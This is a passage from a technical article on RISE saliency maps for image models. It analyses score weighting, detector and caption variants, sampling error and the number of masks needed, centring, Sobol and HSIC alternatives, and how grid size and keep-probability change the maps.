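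| The score is 0.9 when | Effect of A alone | Effect of B alone | Interaction of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both visible | 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| A or B is visible, or both | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Baniecki and colleagues prove that a feature's weighted Banzhaf value in a pairwise model is its own effect plus p times the sum of its interactions, where p is the probability of keeping each feature. For cell A, this value is 0.8p if the model needs both cells and 0.8 − 0.8p if either is enough. These values are equal only at p = 0.5, RISE's usual setting. At p = 0.25 they are 0.2 and 0.6, so in this simple case a second map made with a different p would distinguish them.

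Estimating the interactions directly is more general but requires many more estimates. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 cells and 1,176 pairs. One of the models that Baniecki and colleagues discuss divides its input into 196 image patches and 30 pieces of text, which makes 25,425 pairs. Pairs are also hard to display on a heat map, which shows only one number per pixel.

### Captions, boxes and other outputs

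Any single number that the model produces for a masked image can serve as the weight, because the derivation does not require f to be a class probability. Xplique lets users supply their own function to compute the weight, provided it returns one number.

Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a model that writes image captions one word at a time. The score is the probability of the next word, given the image and the words so far:

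f = P[next word | image, earlier words]

To explain a word in a caption, RISE masks the image but leaves the earlier words unchanged. For a photograph captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street", it produced one map for "horse" and another for "carriage". The sentence doesn't have to come from the model, so RISE also produced a map for "white", a word that is not in the caption.

When the model predicts "carriage", it has already received the words "A horse and", which may make the word likely even if the carriage is hidden. The part of the score that comes from the text alone is the same under every mask, so it raises the constant but doesn't change the covariance. A word that the grammar makes almost certain would have a nearly flat map with high values everywhere.

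Object detectors need more work because they don't have one fixed output per object. A detector proposes many boxes, each with class probabilities and sometimes an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains any object at all. The proposals change when part of the image is hidden. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which scores a masked image by how well the detector still finds a chosen target. It compares the target with every proposal by multiplying three numbers:

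- the overlap of the two boxes, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together
- the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, which is 1 if the two lists are proportional
- the proposal's objectness score, if the detector gives one

Each proposal's overlap, class similarity and objectness are multiplied together, and the mask's weight is the highest product among all the proposals. Suppose one proposal has an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7, for a product of 0.50. Another has 0.5, 0.95 and 0.9, for a product of 0.43, so the mask gets a weight of 0.50. Because the numbers are multiplied, a proposal gets a low score if either its location or its label is wrong.

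The target can be any box and label the user chooses, so D-RISE can make a map for an object that the detector missed. The same set of masked images can be used for every target in the picture. Processing an image with 5,000 masks took about 70 seconds for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. Some of the maps highlighted areas outside the detected box, such as the tap above a sink and the poles beside a pair of skis.

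Datumaro counts a detection only if the label matches and the overlap is at least 0.9, and then uses the detector's confidence as the weight. If masking shifts a box so that the overlap drops from 0.91 to 0.89, the box's contribution falls to zero, whereas in D-RISE it would barely change.

For models that label every pixel, Euranova's SegRISE uses the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the original and new segmentations, divided by the sum of their areas. Baniecki and colleagues score how well an image matches a caption by the cosine similarity between the model's numerical representations of the two.

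Some outputs need converting before they can serve as weights. Hatakeyama and colleagues worked with a model that measures a distance d between two photographs to recognise whether they show the same person. A few masked images with very large distances would have dominated the sum, so the researchers used exp(−d/d₀) as the weight, where d₀ is the distance before masking. When d is ten times d₀, the weight is about 0.00005.

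The conversion also ensures that important pixels get high values. A distance rises when something important is hidden, so averaging the visible parts of the masks with distances as weights would give important pixels the lowest values. Any measure of change has the same problem. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), for example, applies RISE-style masks to a robot's camera images and weights them by divergences, which measure how much the masking changes the model's output. A method of this kind has to assign each weight to the hidden parts of the mask, or reverse the sign.

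### Which changes can reorder the pixels?

Unlike the published formula, TorchRay divides the total by the number of masks but not by the keep-probability p, and it passes the model's output through a sigmoid instead of a softmax. MindSpore's code and the formula in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* also leave out the division by p, while DIANNA passes both p and the number of masks to its normalising function.

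Leaving out the division by p changes the importance values but not their ranking, because p is the same at every pixel. In the four-cell example, an importance of 0.9 becomes 0.45, which is no longer the mean score when the cell is visible. With a keep-probability of 0.1, it would become 0.09, so maps made with different keep-probabilities would not be on the same scale. Dividing each pixel by its own value in the average mask, instead of by p, could reorder pixels that are nearly tied, because that value varies slightly from pixel to pixel.

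Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid can change the ranking substantially. The sigmoid turns a raw score z into 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), ignoring the other classes. Take a photograph of a cow, a sheep and some grass, and a model with only two classes. The raw score for "cow" rises by 2 when the cow is visible and by 0.5 when the sheep is, since the animals look a little alike. The raw score for "sheep" rises by 2 when the sheep is visible. Both start at zero, and the grass affects neither. With a keep-probability of 0.5, the RISE values for "cow" are:

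| Region | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Sheep | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Grass | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The sheep ranks below the grass with the softmax and above it with the sigmoid. Both maps are correct, because the sheep raises the model's raw score for "cow" but also makes "cow" less probable relative to "sheep". Anyone comparing results from two libraries should therefore check which function each one uses.

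MindSpore's documentation suggests a softmax for models that choose one label and a sigmoid for models that can give several. Using a sigmoid on a model trained with a softmax can make the scores of different masked images nearly equal. Adding the same amount to every raw score changes the sigmoid's outputs but not the softmax probabilities, so training with a softmax can leave the raw scores in a range where the sigmoid barely varies. For example, if hiding an object lowers its class's raw score from 12 to 6, and the only rival stays at 9, the softmax probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05, while the sigmoid output falls only from 0.99999 to 0.998.

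Because RISE averages the scores, applying a function to each score can change how the pixels rank, even if the function keeps the scores in the same order. Suppose that masks showing region X but not region Y give a probability of 0.9 or 0.01, equally often, depending on the rest of the mask, while masks showing Y but not X always give 0.4. Masks that show both regions, or neither, don't affect which one ranks higher. Over the remaining masks, the mean probability is 0.455 for X and 0.4 for Y, so RISE ranks X higher. If the user explains the logarithm of the probability instead, the means are −2.36 for X and −0.92 for Y, so RISE ranks Y higher.

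## How many masks are needed, and what goes wrong with too few?

RISE averages over a random sample of masks, so two runs on the same image with different masks give different maps. Halving these differences takes four times as many masks. Whether a given number is enough depends on how large the random differences are compared with the real differences in importance between pixels.

### The size of the error

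The easiest case is a model that gives every masked image nearly the same score, c. A pixel's importance is then just c/p times its average mask value. With hard-edged masks, the value at a pixel is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, which has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The average of N such values has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Multiplying by c/p gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the value that infinitely many masks would give:

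standard error ≈ c √((1 − p)/(pN))

For c = 0.5, p = 0.5 and N = 8,000, this is 0.0056. Soft edges reduce it by about a third, to 0.0037, because a pixel that blends several cells varies less from mask to mask.

An error of 0.0056 should be compared with the range of the map rather than with the score of 0.5. In both traffic-sign maps that Hatakeyama and colleagues described, the range is a little over a third of the middle value. At 8,000 masks, the standard error is 1.1% of the mean score, or about a thirtieth of that range.

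However, the error varies across the map, and the highest and lowest of 49 independent values typically lie about 4.5 standard errors apart. In a map with a mean score of 0.5, noise alone would therefore produce a range of about 0.025 (0.017 with soft edges). If the real differences between pixels are no larger than that, the hottest spot may well be due to chance, but a program that stretches each map to the full colour scale will still show it in bright red.

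The defaults in some libraries are much noisier than the original settings. As a share of the mean score, and with hard edges, the standard error is:

| Settings | Masks | Keep-probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ResNet50 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 1.1% |
| Original, VGG16 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| DIANNA, if it chooses 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.2% |
| DIANNA, if it chooses 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
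| Muppet | 800 | 0.1 | 10.6% |

With Muppet's settings, noise could make the values in a map vary by about a third of the mean score, even after allowing for the masks' soft edges. That is almost the whole range of either traffic-sign map.

Real scores vary from mask to mask, which adds to the error. For a pixel that has no effect on the score, the standard error is

√(mean score² + σ²) × √((1 − p)/(pN))

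where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. With a mean of 0.5 and σ of 0.2, it comes to 0.0060 at 8,000 masks. Most of this error comes from the mean score, which has nothing to do with where anything is in the picture, so a better formula can remove it.

### How maps settle down

Petsiuk and colleagues chose how many masks to use by experiment, but they don't report how the maps changed with the number. They say RISE sometimes gives noisy maps, especially when the objects in a picture differ in size. Their appendix shows failures in which the important features are highlighted but the background is noisy, which they attribute partly to sampling only some of the possible masks.

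In their three runs with ResNet50, the deletion score averaged 0.1076 with a standard deviation of only 0.0005. This understates how much individual maps vary, because each run's score is an average over the ImageNet validation images, which cancels out much of the error in individual maps. Sakowicz repeated the experiment and got 0.0988 with a standard deviation of 0.0145, about 29 times as large, and could not explain the discrepancy. A likely reason is that Sakowicz calculated the standard deviation between runs for each image, then averaged the results. If so, the larger figure is the better guide for someone looking at a single map.

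Sakowicz also recorded how the scores improved as masks accumulated. These are averages for 142 photographs with one object each, over eight combinations of grid size and keep-probability:

| Masks | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.616 | 75.9% |
| 250 | 0.111 | 0.639 | 83.1% |
| 500 | 0.105 | 0.651 | 83.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.098 | 0.661 | 85.3% |
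| 4,000 | 0.091 | 0.670 | 86.6% |

Most of the improvement in the map comes from the first thousand masks. That is enough to show roughly which parts of the image affect the model's output, at least with a coarse grid. Sakowicz estimates that coarse grids need about 300 masks for a stable map, but found that maps from grids finer than 12 by 12 stayed noisy with fewer than about 10,000.

A more direct test is to make two maps with independent masks and see whether they agree. Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues did this in *GeoXplain* (2026) with Aurora, a global weather forecasting model. The score was one number from the forecast, such as the average humidity over part of the Alps, and the masks replaced parts of an input field with a smoothed version. The average correlation between independent maps was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024.

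These two numbers fit the theory remarkably well. Suppose both maps contain the same real pattern plus independent noise, and the variance of the noise falls in proportion to 1/N. Their correlation is then

N / (N + k)

where k is the number of masks at which the noise is as strong as the pattern. A correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks implies that k is about 480, which correctly predicts 0.06 at 32 masks. It also predicts that a correlation of 0.9 would take about 4,300 masks and 0.95 about 9,000. The grid had 648 cells (18 by 36), so these totals don't carry over to a 7 by 7 grid on a photograph.

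The formula carries over, and it gives users a check that takes little compute. If two maps, each made from 4,000 masks, have a correlation of 0.8, then k is 1,000. Averaging them gives a map based on 8,000 masks, which should correlate at about 0.89 with another map made from 8,000 masks.

Koprolin and colleagues also report a "self-correlation" that rises from 0.30 to 1.00. This is weaker evidence because it apparently compares the map at each stage of a run with that run's final map. If so, it has to reach 1.00 however noisy the final map is.

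### What it costs

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) reports that a RISE map for ResNet50 took 13.2 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.015 seconds for Grad-CAM. That is tolerable for one photograph, but the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take 400 million runs of the model and more than seven days. Sakowicz needed 2.4 billion runs to compare RISE with VRISE on ResNet50, running each method three times.

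Sakowicz therefore ran the model with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which can nearly halve the time. The deletion and insertion scores changed by less than 0.5% on average, but the largest change in a single score was about 25%. Lower precision therefore works well for a large benchmark but is riskier for studying a few images closely.

### When the map shows only the masks

Sampling error distorts the map most when the score hardly changes from mask to mask. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that for some images RISE produced almost the same map whatever the picture showed. That map nearly matched the average mask, which is the mean of all the masks, unweighted by score. They counted an image as showing "degradation" if the correlation between its map and the average mask was above 0.8, and 7.4% of images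 did.

They attribute the degradation to two causes. The first is that the probability sometimes stays almost the same whichever part of the image is hidden, for example because the object nearly fills the picture. The second is an inherent bias in RISE's masks, which treat some parts of the image differently from others.

The first part follows from the arithmetic. For any sample of masks, the RISE map equals

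(mean score × average mask + covariance between score and mask) / p

If the model's scores are constant, their covariance with the masks is zero and the map shows only the average mask. Nearly constant scores can have almost the same effect. With a mean score of 0.9, a keep-probability of 0.5 and 8,000 soft-edged masks, chance unevenness in the average mask gives the map a standard deviation of about 0.0067 across its pixels. If the covariance has an unrelated pattern, the map's correlation with the average mask exceeds 0.8 only when that pattern contributes less than three-quarters as much, or about 0.005. With 2,000 masks this threshold doubles to 0.010, so maps should degrade in this way more often as the number of masks falls.

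The expected mask value is p at every pixel, so RISE doesn't favour any part of the image when averaged over many masks. But a finite set of masks leaves some places visible slightly more often than others by chance, and these places look brighter in the saliency map. Chance alone doesn't explain why different images would share a pattern. That requires the program to reuse its masks from image to image, as TorchRay does by default, or to handle the borders in a way that dims the edges. Generating new masks would distinguish the two causes, because only a chance pattern would change.

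The repair is simple: subtract the mean score from each score before weighting the masks. This is called centring. Another option is to divide each pixel's total by its own average mask value instead of by p. Suppose every one of 8,000 masked images scores 0.9, and chance leaves one pixel visible in 4,040 of them and another in 3,960:

| Calculation | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RISE | 0.909 | 0.891 |
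| Debiased RISE, using p = 0.5 | +0.018 | −0.018 |
| Scores centred before weighting | 0 | 0 |
| Divided by the observed average mask | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Debiased RISE makes this error worse. It doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, so the false pattern remains, but it is now twice as large and has both positive and negative values. A reader could conclude that the second pixel is evidence against the class, when neither pixel has any effect.

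The order of the steps also matters, because subtracting the mean score from a finished map shifts every pixel by the same amount and does not correct the map. Anyone who has kept the average mask can still centre a finished map without running the model again, by multiplying the average mask by the mean score, dividing by p, and subtracting the result from the map pixel by pixel.

Centring also helps with ordinary images, because it removes the mean score from the formula for the standard error. In the earlier example, with a mean of 0.5 and σ of 0.2, the error at an irrelevant pixel falls from 0.0060 to 0.0022. Matching that without centring would take about 58,000 masks instead of 8,000. The benefit is much smaller if the scores are usually low and only occasionally high. With a mean of 0.1 and the same σ, matching the centred error would take only 25% more masks.

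Koprolin and colleagues centre their version of RISE for a similar reason. They estimate the slope of the score against each location's mask value, which removes the constant part of the forecast. Qiu and colleagues' RISE+ instead gives less weight to masked images that differ from the training data.

Centring cannot add information that is missing from the scores. If hiding parts of a picture barely changes the score, the centred map is close to zero everywhere, and stretching it to the full colour scale would turn the remaining noise into a heat map again. The colour scale should therefore include its numbers.

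### Masks that hide everything or nothing

Masks that hide the whole image or none of it are uninformative, but they are a problem only when the grid is coarse and the keep-probability is extreme. With 16 cells and a keep-probability of 0.125, for example, each mask has a nearly 12% chance (0.875¹⁶) of hiding every cell.

Sakowicz tested the effect of excluding uninformative masks by comparing seven maps made with the exclusion and seven made without it to reference maps built from 50,000 masks each. The maps made with the exclusion approached the references faster, but this advantage faded as masks accumulated. The references also excluded uninformative masks, which may have slightly biased the comparison.

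The advantage should be modest. Losing 12% of the masks is like using 880 instead of 1,000, which raises the standard error by about 6%. The loss matters most in a short run, where a few wasted masks are a large share of the total.

Excluding the fully hidden grids also raises the share of visible cells, in this case from 12.5% to about 14.2%. The program should divide by the new share to preserve the meaning of the map's values, although the ranking is the same either way. Shuffling the cells and showing exactly two in every grid avoids the problem.

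Sakowicz also built a faster generator that draws grids in the usual way and replaces only the uninformative ones. It took about 0.6 milliseconds to generate 1,000 grids of 3 by 3 cells on a graphics processor, compared with 5.3 milliseconds for shuffling. Running ResNet50 on 1,000 masked images takes about 1.6 seconds at the speed Fel and colleagues measured, so either generator adds little to the total time.

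### A guaranteed number of masks

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, derived a number of masks that guarantees a given accuracy. RELAX uses RISE's masks to explain a representation, the list of numbers into which a network converts an image, instead of a class score. Each mask's weight is the cosine similarity between the representations of the masked and the original image. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, the error at a pixel is below t with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that

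N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99. But with t and δ both 0.01, their formula gives 5.298/0.0002, or about 26,500 masks. With 3,000 masks, it guarantees only an error below 0.03 at the same probability.

RISE divides by p and RELAX doesn't, so the same guarantee for RISE at p = 0.5 would take four times as many masks, about 106,000. The bound covers the worst possible scores, and typical errors are smaller. For a constant score of 0.5 and hard-edged masks, the standard error formula gives about 16,600 masks to keep 99% of errors below 0.01.

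*REPEAT* (2024), which runs RELAX several times to estimate its uncertainty, proposes a looser requirement that replaces the assumed range of 0 to 1 with the minimum and maximum of the similarities. The number of masks required by this kind of bound grows with the square of the range, so similarities that span only 0.2 would seem to need one twenty-fifth as many.

A narrow range of similarities justifies fewer masks only if the program centres the similarities first, because RELAX averages the similarity multiplied by the mask value. Even if every similarity were exactly 0.9, that product would still range from 0 to 0.9, which is the same problem as in the degraded maps. *REPEAT* also argues that fewer masks make the repeated runs more varied, which is useful when the aim is to combine them. That may be a good reason to use short runs, but it doesn't make any single run more accurate.

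### Getting more from each run

Petsiuk and colleagues left smarter sampling to future work. The Sobol method of Fel and colleagues changes both the sampling and the quantity it estimates. A cell's total Sobol index is the share of the score's variance that involves that cell, either alone or in combination with others. The method works as follows:

1. Draw two sets of 32 masks, A and B, from a sequence designed to cover the possibilities more evenly than random draws. The cells can take any value from 0 to 1.
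2. For each cell, copy the masks in A but take that one cell's value from B.
3. Run the model on all the masked images.
4. For each cell, average the squared differences between the scores for A and for the altered copies. Divide by twice the variance of the scores.

With an 11 by 11 grid, this takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs. One map took 6.4 seconds, about half as long as RISE took.

The method is appealing largely because of its paired masks. Each altered copy differs from its partner in one cell, so if that cell has no effect, the two scores are equal and the cell's index is exactly zero, even in a small sample. RISE compares averages over masks that differ in many cells at once, so its estimate for an irrelevant cell converges to the correct value only as the number of masks grows.

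Fel and colleagues measured how quickly Sobol and RISE maps settle, using 500 ImageNet photographs and a 7 by 7 grid for both methods. They compared each method's map with its own map after 10,000 runs. The rank correlation was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE after 1,000 runs, and 0.97 for Sobol and 0.73 for RISE after 7,000. These correlations measure stability, not correctness, and RISE's 10,000-mask map is itself a noisy standard.

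They also cut the Sobol method to 492 runs, about a sixteenth of RISE's 8,000, and describe the result as competitive. Its deletion score, where lower is better, rose from 0.121 at the full budget to 0.151. That is worse than both RISE (0.127) and Grad-CAM (0.141) on the same network.

A Sobol index has no sign because the differences are squared, so a cell that lowers the score can look as important as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version that hides each cell once in the full image to see whether the score rises or falls. Each index is also a share of the score's variance, so a Sobol map can show some cells as highly important even when the score barely changes.

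Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, avoid the need for separate masks for each cell. Like RISE, their method uses one set of random masks for the whole grid, with each patch either visible or hidden. It then measures how strongly the score depends on each patch with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For n masks, the estimate is

HSIC = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

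K is a table with a row and a column for every mask. For a given patch, an entry is 1 if the patch is in the same state in both masks and 0 otherwise. L is a similar table that records how close the two masks' scores are. H subtracts the averages from the tables, and tr adds up the diagonal of the product. The result is high if masks with the patch in the same state also tend to have similar scores.

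If L contained simple products of scores, HSIC would be proportional to the square of the covariance that RISE estimates. Novello and colleagues instead use a bell-shaped measure of similarity, which can detect other kinds of dependence. For example, showing a patch might make the scores more variable without changing their average, an effect that HSIC can detect but RISE would miss. Like the Sobol index, HSIC doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the score.

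Novello and colleagues report that their method is up to eight times as fast as the previous best black-box methods and scores just as well. The tables built from the masks can also show how much pairs of patches matter together, without extra runs of the model.

The newest alternatives search for good masks instead of averaging over random ones. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* describes a greedy search that repeatedly adds whichever region raises the score most. With 64 regions, trying every remaining region at each step takes 2,080 runs, and the number of runs grows with the square of the number of regions. With a faster search called PhaseWin, it grows only in proportion to the number of regions.

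The same 2026 work introduces TRACE, which looks for the best set of a fixed number of regions. It draws random sets of that size, keeps the highest-scoring ones, makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round, and repeats. The user fixes the number of rounds and the number of sets per round, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on how finely the image is divided.

Unlike RISE, TRACE gives a small set of regions that together produce a high score. In the earlier two-goldfish example, the best small set may contain only one fish, while RISE gives both fish high values.

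## How do the size of the cells and the share left visible change the map?

More masks reduce the random error in a RISE map, but even an unlimited number would not remove the effects of the grid and the keep-probability. These two settings determine which combinations of regions are left visible, so changing either one changes the averages in the map.

### Large cells and small cells

RISE shows or hides each cell as a unit, so it can't tell apart two things that lie in the same cell. In a 7 by 7 grid on a 224-pixel image, the cells are about 37 pixels wide, so two birds closer together than that tend to appear and disappear together. Smaller cells can separate the birds, but each cell then contains less of what the model needs to recognise a bird.

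Suppose an object fills four cells, and the user halves the width of the cells so that the object fills 16. With a keep-probability of 0.5, all four of the larger cells are visible in one mask out of 16, or about 250 masks in a set of 4,000. All 16 of the smaller cells are visible in one mask out of 65,536, so probably no mask in a set of 4,000 will show the whole object.

The effect of cell size depends on the model. If the score equals the share of the object that is visible, RISE gives each of the object's cells a value (1 − p)/k higher than that of an irrelevant cell, where k is the number of cells the object fills. Halving the cell width reduces this contrast from 0.125 to 0.031 but hardly changes the noise. An equally clear map then takes about 14 times as many masks, or four times as many if the program centres the scores first. If the model instead gives 0.9 when the whole object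 is visible and 0.1 otherwise, the same halving reduces the contrast from 0.05 to about 0.00001, which no practical number of masks would reveal. Real classifiers fall between these two cases, because they can often recognise an object from part of it.

The best cell size therefore depends on the size of the objects. Sakowicz measured the boxes people had drawn around objects in ImageNet's validation photographs. When a photograph has a single object, the box covers 49% of the image on average, or about 18 cells of a 7 by 7 grid. When there are five or more, each box covers about 8%, or three cells.

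Sakowicz also ran RISE on all 50,000 of these photographs, using the original settings for ResNet50. Accuracy in the pointing game was 88.7% for photographs with one object, 84.6% for those with two to four, and 75.9% for those with five or more. When a photograph has more objects, they are smaller and their boxes together cover slightly less of the picture, so a hit is no more likely by chance.

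### Tests of different grids

Sakowicz's master's thesis includes a direct test of both settings on 200 random ImageNet photographs, using ResNet50 and 4,000 masks per map. The results for RISE were:

| Grid | Keep-probability | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 0.25 | 0.112 | 0.630 | 77.3% |
| 4 by 4 | 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.628 | 71.3% |
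| 5 by 5 | 0.25 | 0.101 | 0.641 | 83.8% |
| 5 by 5 | 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.643 | 78.9% |
| 7 by 7 | 0.25 | 0.094 | 0.648 | 88.7% |
| 7 by 7 | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.658 | 85.4% |
| 9 by 9 | 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.646 | 90.3% |
| 9 by 9 | 0.5 | 0.093 | 0.661 | 85.9% |

Finer grids did better on nearly every measure, but most of the gain came before the grid reached 7 by 7. At a keep-probability of 0.5, the half-point difference in the pointing game between 7 by 7 and 9 by 9 is too small to mean much with 200 photographs. The test stopped at 9 by 9, so it doesn't show where finer grids would start to do worse. In RISE, finer grids also give the masks sharper edges, which may account for some of the improvement.

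A keep-probability of 0.25 beat 0.5 on deletion and the pointing game for every grid, but 0.5 was better on insertion for all but the coarsest grid. The best value can therefore depend on which metric is used to tune it.

Sakowicz recommends leaving 20% to 50% of the cells visible. That range comes mainly from a search that covered keep-probabilities from 0.125 to 0.875 but used only two photographs. The 200-photograph test can't confirm the limits of the range, because the two keep-probabilities it tested both lie within them. Sakowicz acknowledges that the two photographs were less representative than expected. For example, with 49 cells and a keep-probability of 0.5, irregular cells made the deletion score 36% worse on the photograph with several objects, but 4% better on such photographs in the larger test.

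Finer grids did not reliably help with photographs of manufactured goods. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tested three grids on MVTec AD, a collection of product photographs with and without defects. Four networks had learned to classify the pictures as good or defective. One of them, ViT-Tiny, is a small vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. The deletion scores were:

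| Grid | ResNet18 with attention modules | Swin-Tiny | DenseNet121 | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 (200 images) | 0.886 | 0.709 | 0.938 | 0.656 |
| 16 by 16 (50 images) | 0.893 | 0.855 | 0.960 | 0.989 |
| 32 by 32 (50 images) | 0.839 | 0.795 | 0.939 | 0.914 |

Only ResNet18 improved noticeably with the finest grid, and ViT-Tiny got much worse. The comparison is weak because the study scored the coarse grid on 200 photographs and the finer ones on only 50, so some of the change may come from the choice of photographs. The number of masks, the fill value and the amount of smoothing remain untested. The study normally used 4,000 masks, which is probably far too few for a grid of 1,024 cells because finer grids need more masks.

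ViT-Tiny's score of 0.989 is also odd, because it means the network's probability for its original answer averaged about 99% while the tester blanked out the entire photograph. Perhaps the network treats blank areas as defects. If so, hiding the real defect would barely lower the score, and no choice of grid would help much.

### When a border cuts through an object

A cell border that runs through an object can make the object look less important, because many masks then show only part of it. Sakowicz calls this feature slicing and demonstrates it on a photograph of several goldfish. The demonstration uses 1,000 masks, a keep-probability of 0.125, and hand-placed cells instead of a square grid.

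At first each fish had its own cell, and one fish had the highest value. Sakowicz then added a border through that fish, and a different fish had the highest value. After he added another border through the second fish, the highest value belonged to a piece of the first. On the same colour scale as the earlier maps, the last map seemed to show nothing important anywhere, though neither the photograph nor the model had changed.

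A simple example shows why. Suppose the model gives 0.9 for a whole fish, 0.3 for half a fish and 0.1 for none. The exact RISE values are:

| | Fish, p = 0.125 | Water, p = 0.125 | Fish, p = 0.5 | Water, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fish in one cell | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Fish cut across two cells | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Splitting the fish between cells reduces the contrast between fish and water by about two-thirds at a keep-probability of 0.125, and by half at 0.5. The reduction is larger when few cells are visible because a mask that shows one half of the fish then seldom shows the other.

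The goldfish demonstration is a worst case because its cell borders never moved. RISE shifts each mask by a random offset, so the borders fall in different places and cut two equally large fish about equally often. Neither fish then gains much from its position. MindSpore's masks reduce the effect of position less well because they shift by less than half a cell.

Even with offsets, cell borders still cut through features. A square feature half as wide as a cell has an even chance of avoiding the vertical borders and the same chance of avoiding the horizontal ones, so it stays in one piece in about a quarter of the masks. A feature wider than a cell is always cut. Offsets therefore correct for a feature's position but not its size, so a small fish can still look more important than a large one that the model recognises equally well.

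### Credit for irrelevant cells

Each masked image has a single score, which RISE adds to every visible cell, relevant or not. Sakowicz calls the resulting error saliency misattribution. Suppose the model's score is 0.9 when one cell is visible and 0.1 otherwise. That cell has a saliency of 0.9 at any keep-probability p, while an irrelevant cell has a saliency of 0.1 + 0.8p, which is 0.2 when p is 0.125, 0.5 when p is 0.5, and 0.82 when p is 0.9.

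Sakowicz illustrates this with a picture of a dog in the top cell, a cat at the bottom right and nothing relevant at the bottom left. As the keep-probability rose to 0.9, the empty cell's value for "dog" approached that of the dog's cell. The cat's cell stayed low because showing the cat lowers the softmax probability of "dog". Regions with no recognisable object are therefore the most likely to gain undeserved importance.

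Adding masks reduces only the random part of misattribution, although Sakowicz writes that misattribution fades as the number of masks grows. An irrelevant cell's expected value is the mean score, however many masks are used. Debiasing removes this shared level but can't improve the contrast relative to the noise, which also depends on p, the share of cells left visible.

The best keep-probability depends on how much the model needs to see. The next table divides the contrast by the standard error at an irrelevant cell, for 4,000 hard-edged masks, so higher numbers mean a clearer map:

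| The score is 0.9 when | p = 0.125 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular cell is visible | 50 | 40 | 28 | 18 |
| Four particular cells are all visible | 0.3 | 13 | 18 | 15 |

A low keep-probability gives the clearest map when the model needs only one cell, but almost completely hides the pattern when the model needs four. A model that can recognise a dog from its nose alone therefore needs a different setting from one that needs the whole dog, and the user doesn't know in advance which kind they have.

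### The bull mastiff's face

Changing the keep-probability can reverse whether a region seems to help or hurt. In Sakowicz's photograph of a bull mastiff, the map made with a high keep-probability had some of its lowest values around the dog's eyes and snout, while maps made with a low keep-probability did not exclude the face. Sakowicz checked which classes the face suggested and found two other short-faced breeds among them, the pug and the Shih-Tzu.

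To see how this can happen, take a model with three classes: bull mastiff, pug and everything else. "Everything else" always has a raw score of 3, and both breeds start at 0. The face adds 2 to "bull mastiff" and 3 to "pug", while the body adds 5 to "bull mastiff" and 3 to "pug". The softmax probabilities for "bull mastiff" are:

| | Face hidden | Face visible | Effect of the face |
|---|---|---|---|
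| Body hidden | 0.05 | 0.16 | +0.11 |
| Body visible | 0.79 | 0.72 | −0.07 |

When the body is hidden, the main competing class is "everything else", and the face raises the score because it shows a dog. When the body is visible, the model already has strong evidence of a dog, so the main competing class is the pug, and the face lowers the score because it is evidence for a pug. Debiased RISE averages the two effects, weighted by how often the body is hidden or visible, so the face gets +0.07 when p is 0.25, +0.02 when p is 0.5 and −0.05 when p is 0.9.

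A low keep-probability p therefore favours features that suggest the class when little else is visible, and a high p favours features that distinguish it from the most similar classes. Someone who saw only the high-p map might conclude that the model doesn't use a dog's face. Sakowicz thinks the model does rely on the face, because the high-p maps, which ranked it last, scored badly on the deletion and insertion metrics. Sakowicz suggests repeating the test without the softmax to see whether the effect disappears.

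A similar reversal appears when a model compares images with text. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) uses RISE's masks to explain why a model places a photograph near to or far from a caption. The method ranks the masks by the distance between the masked photograph and the caption, adds up the 10% at one end of the ranking and subtracts the 10% at the other. For a photograph of a car and the caption "a bicycle", the map highlighted the wheels at keep-probabilities of 0.01 to 0.1 and the car's body at 0.2 to 0.9. Meijer and Bos suggest that wheels seen alone may look like parts of a bicycle.

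The lowest of those values, a keep-probability of 0.01, needs some caution because about 53% of the masks would hide every cell of the default 8 by 8 grid.

### Masks that mix sizes or follow the picture

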